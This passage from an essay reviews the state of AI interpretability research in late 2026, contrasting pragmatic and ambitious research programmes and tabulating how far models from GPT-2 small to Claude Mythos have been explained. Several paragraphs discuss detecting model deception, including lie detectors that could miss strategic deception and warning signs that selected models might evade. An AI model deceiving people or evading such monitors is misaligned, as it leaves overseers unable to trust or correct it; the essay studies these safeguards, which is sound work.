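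The team mainly recommends testing every project on a "proxy task", an objective task that stands in for the real goal. For example, researchers might try to find a small change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving people. The team advises starting with the simplest methods, including just reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complicated ones only if those fail. It regrets spending much of 2024 reducing dictionaries' reconstruction error, because it never knew how useful a given reduction was.

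Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on GPT-4's dictionary, defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program with print statements, which each reveal a little but can add up to a wrong overall picture. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger. It should also stay useful for longer, because developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing whether it will work on a very different future model.

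Gao disagrees that ambitious research lacks ways to measure progress. One possible measure is the strict test that Bricken and colleagues did not run, in which written explanations stand in for the real activations. Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far. Gao concludes that the methods have plenty of room to improve, and that researchers should work towards those tests through easier ones.

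Gao cites OpenAI's sparse models, in which most connections are zero, as evidence of progress. The GPT-2 small circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. About half a dozen channels and neurons in the sparse models can explain a behaviour of similar complexity. The comparison favours the sparse models because OpenAI trained them from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao thinks the methods could be extended to existing models, but that is still a guess.

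One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because AI systems contain more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter asked how Gao's approach would differ from the pragmatic one if Gao would settle for a good partial answer. I think another commenter gave the better argument for ambition. If developers use an internal warning sign to decide how to change a model, they may select models that no longer show the sign. A deeper explanation could let them fix the cause instead, and might be harder to evade.

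Amodei's position falls between the two. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find most of a model's problems without necessarily explaining everything it does. In April 2025, he expected this within 5 to 10 years, but feared that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Its 2026 audits did not yet meet that standard. The interpretability team's recent change of priorities has also brought Anthropic closer to DeepMind's approach.

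Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging research by the decisions it makes possible. They ask how precisely researchers specify an action and how well they have tested it. A claim that findings "could inform safety research" does badly on both counts. Researchers should also compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, which often do better at changing a model's behaviour. By this standard, the GPT-2 small circuit led to no specific action, though Orgad and colleagues consider such groundwork essential.

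*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, warns that this kind of comparison will favour methods that improve scores over those that produce understanding. The risk is real, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge a version of it. A lie detector that only detects a model thinking "I should lie now" could do very well on a test and miss strategic deception. But the years spent reducing reconstruction error show that researchers can also optimise the wrong metric when they work without practical tests.

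The disagreement is partly about how to divide effort. Nanda's team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not want everyone to abandon it. Neither programme can yet show that a model will never lie, as Olah hoped in 2023. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying a model has no dangerous mechanisms is a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose parameters anyone can download.

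### The size of the gap in December 2026

Nobody outside the leading companies can calculate an exact ratio between the best-explained models and the strongest ones. Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count or architecture of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as *Behold Mythos!* notes. The answer also depends on what counts as an explanation:

| Model | Parameters | What researchers have explained |
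|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | How it chooses a name in one kind of sentence, approximately |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | What the strong activations of individual neurons respond to |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | Some of the steps behind an answer, on about a quarter of the prompts tried |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Undisclosed | Which features at one layer are active during particular actions |

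The size gap has mostly closed for reading features, which Anthropic can do on its newest models, but the most detailed published study of how features combine is of a lightweight model from 2024.

The gap has hardly narrowed for explanations of a whole behaviour across many inputs. If today's strongest models are about as large as GPT-4 reportedly was, they are still about 15,000 times the size of GPT-2 small. Gao proposes a fully interpretable GPT-1, a 2018 model with about 117 million parameters, as the next milestone. Even that may be a long way off. A January 2026 post that links to Gao's essay is titled *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*.
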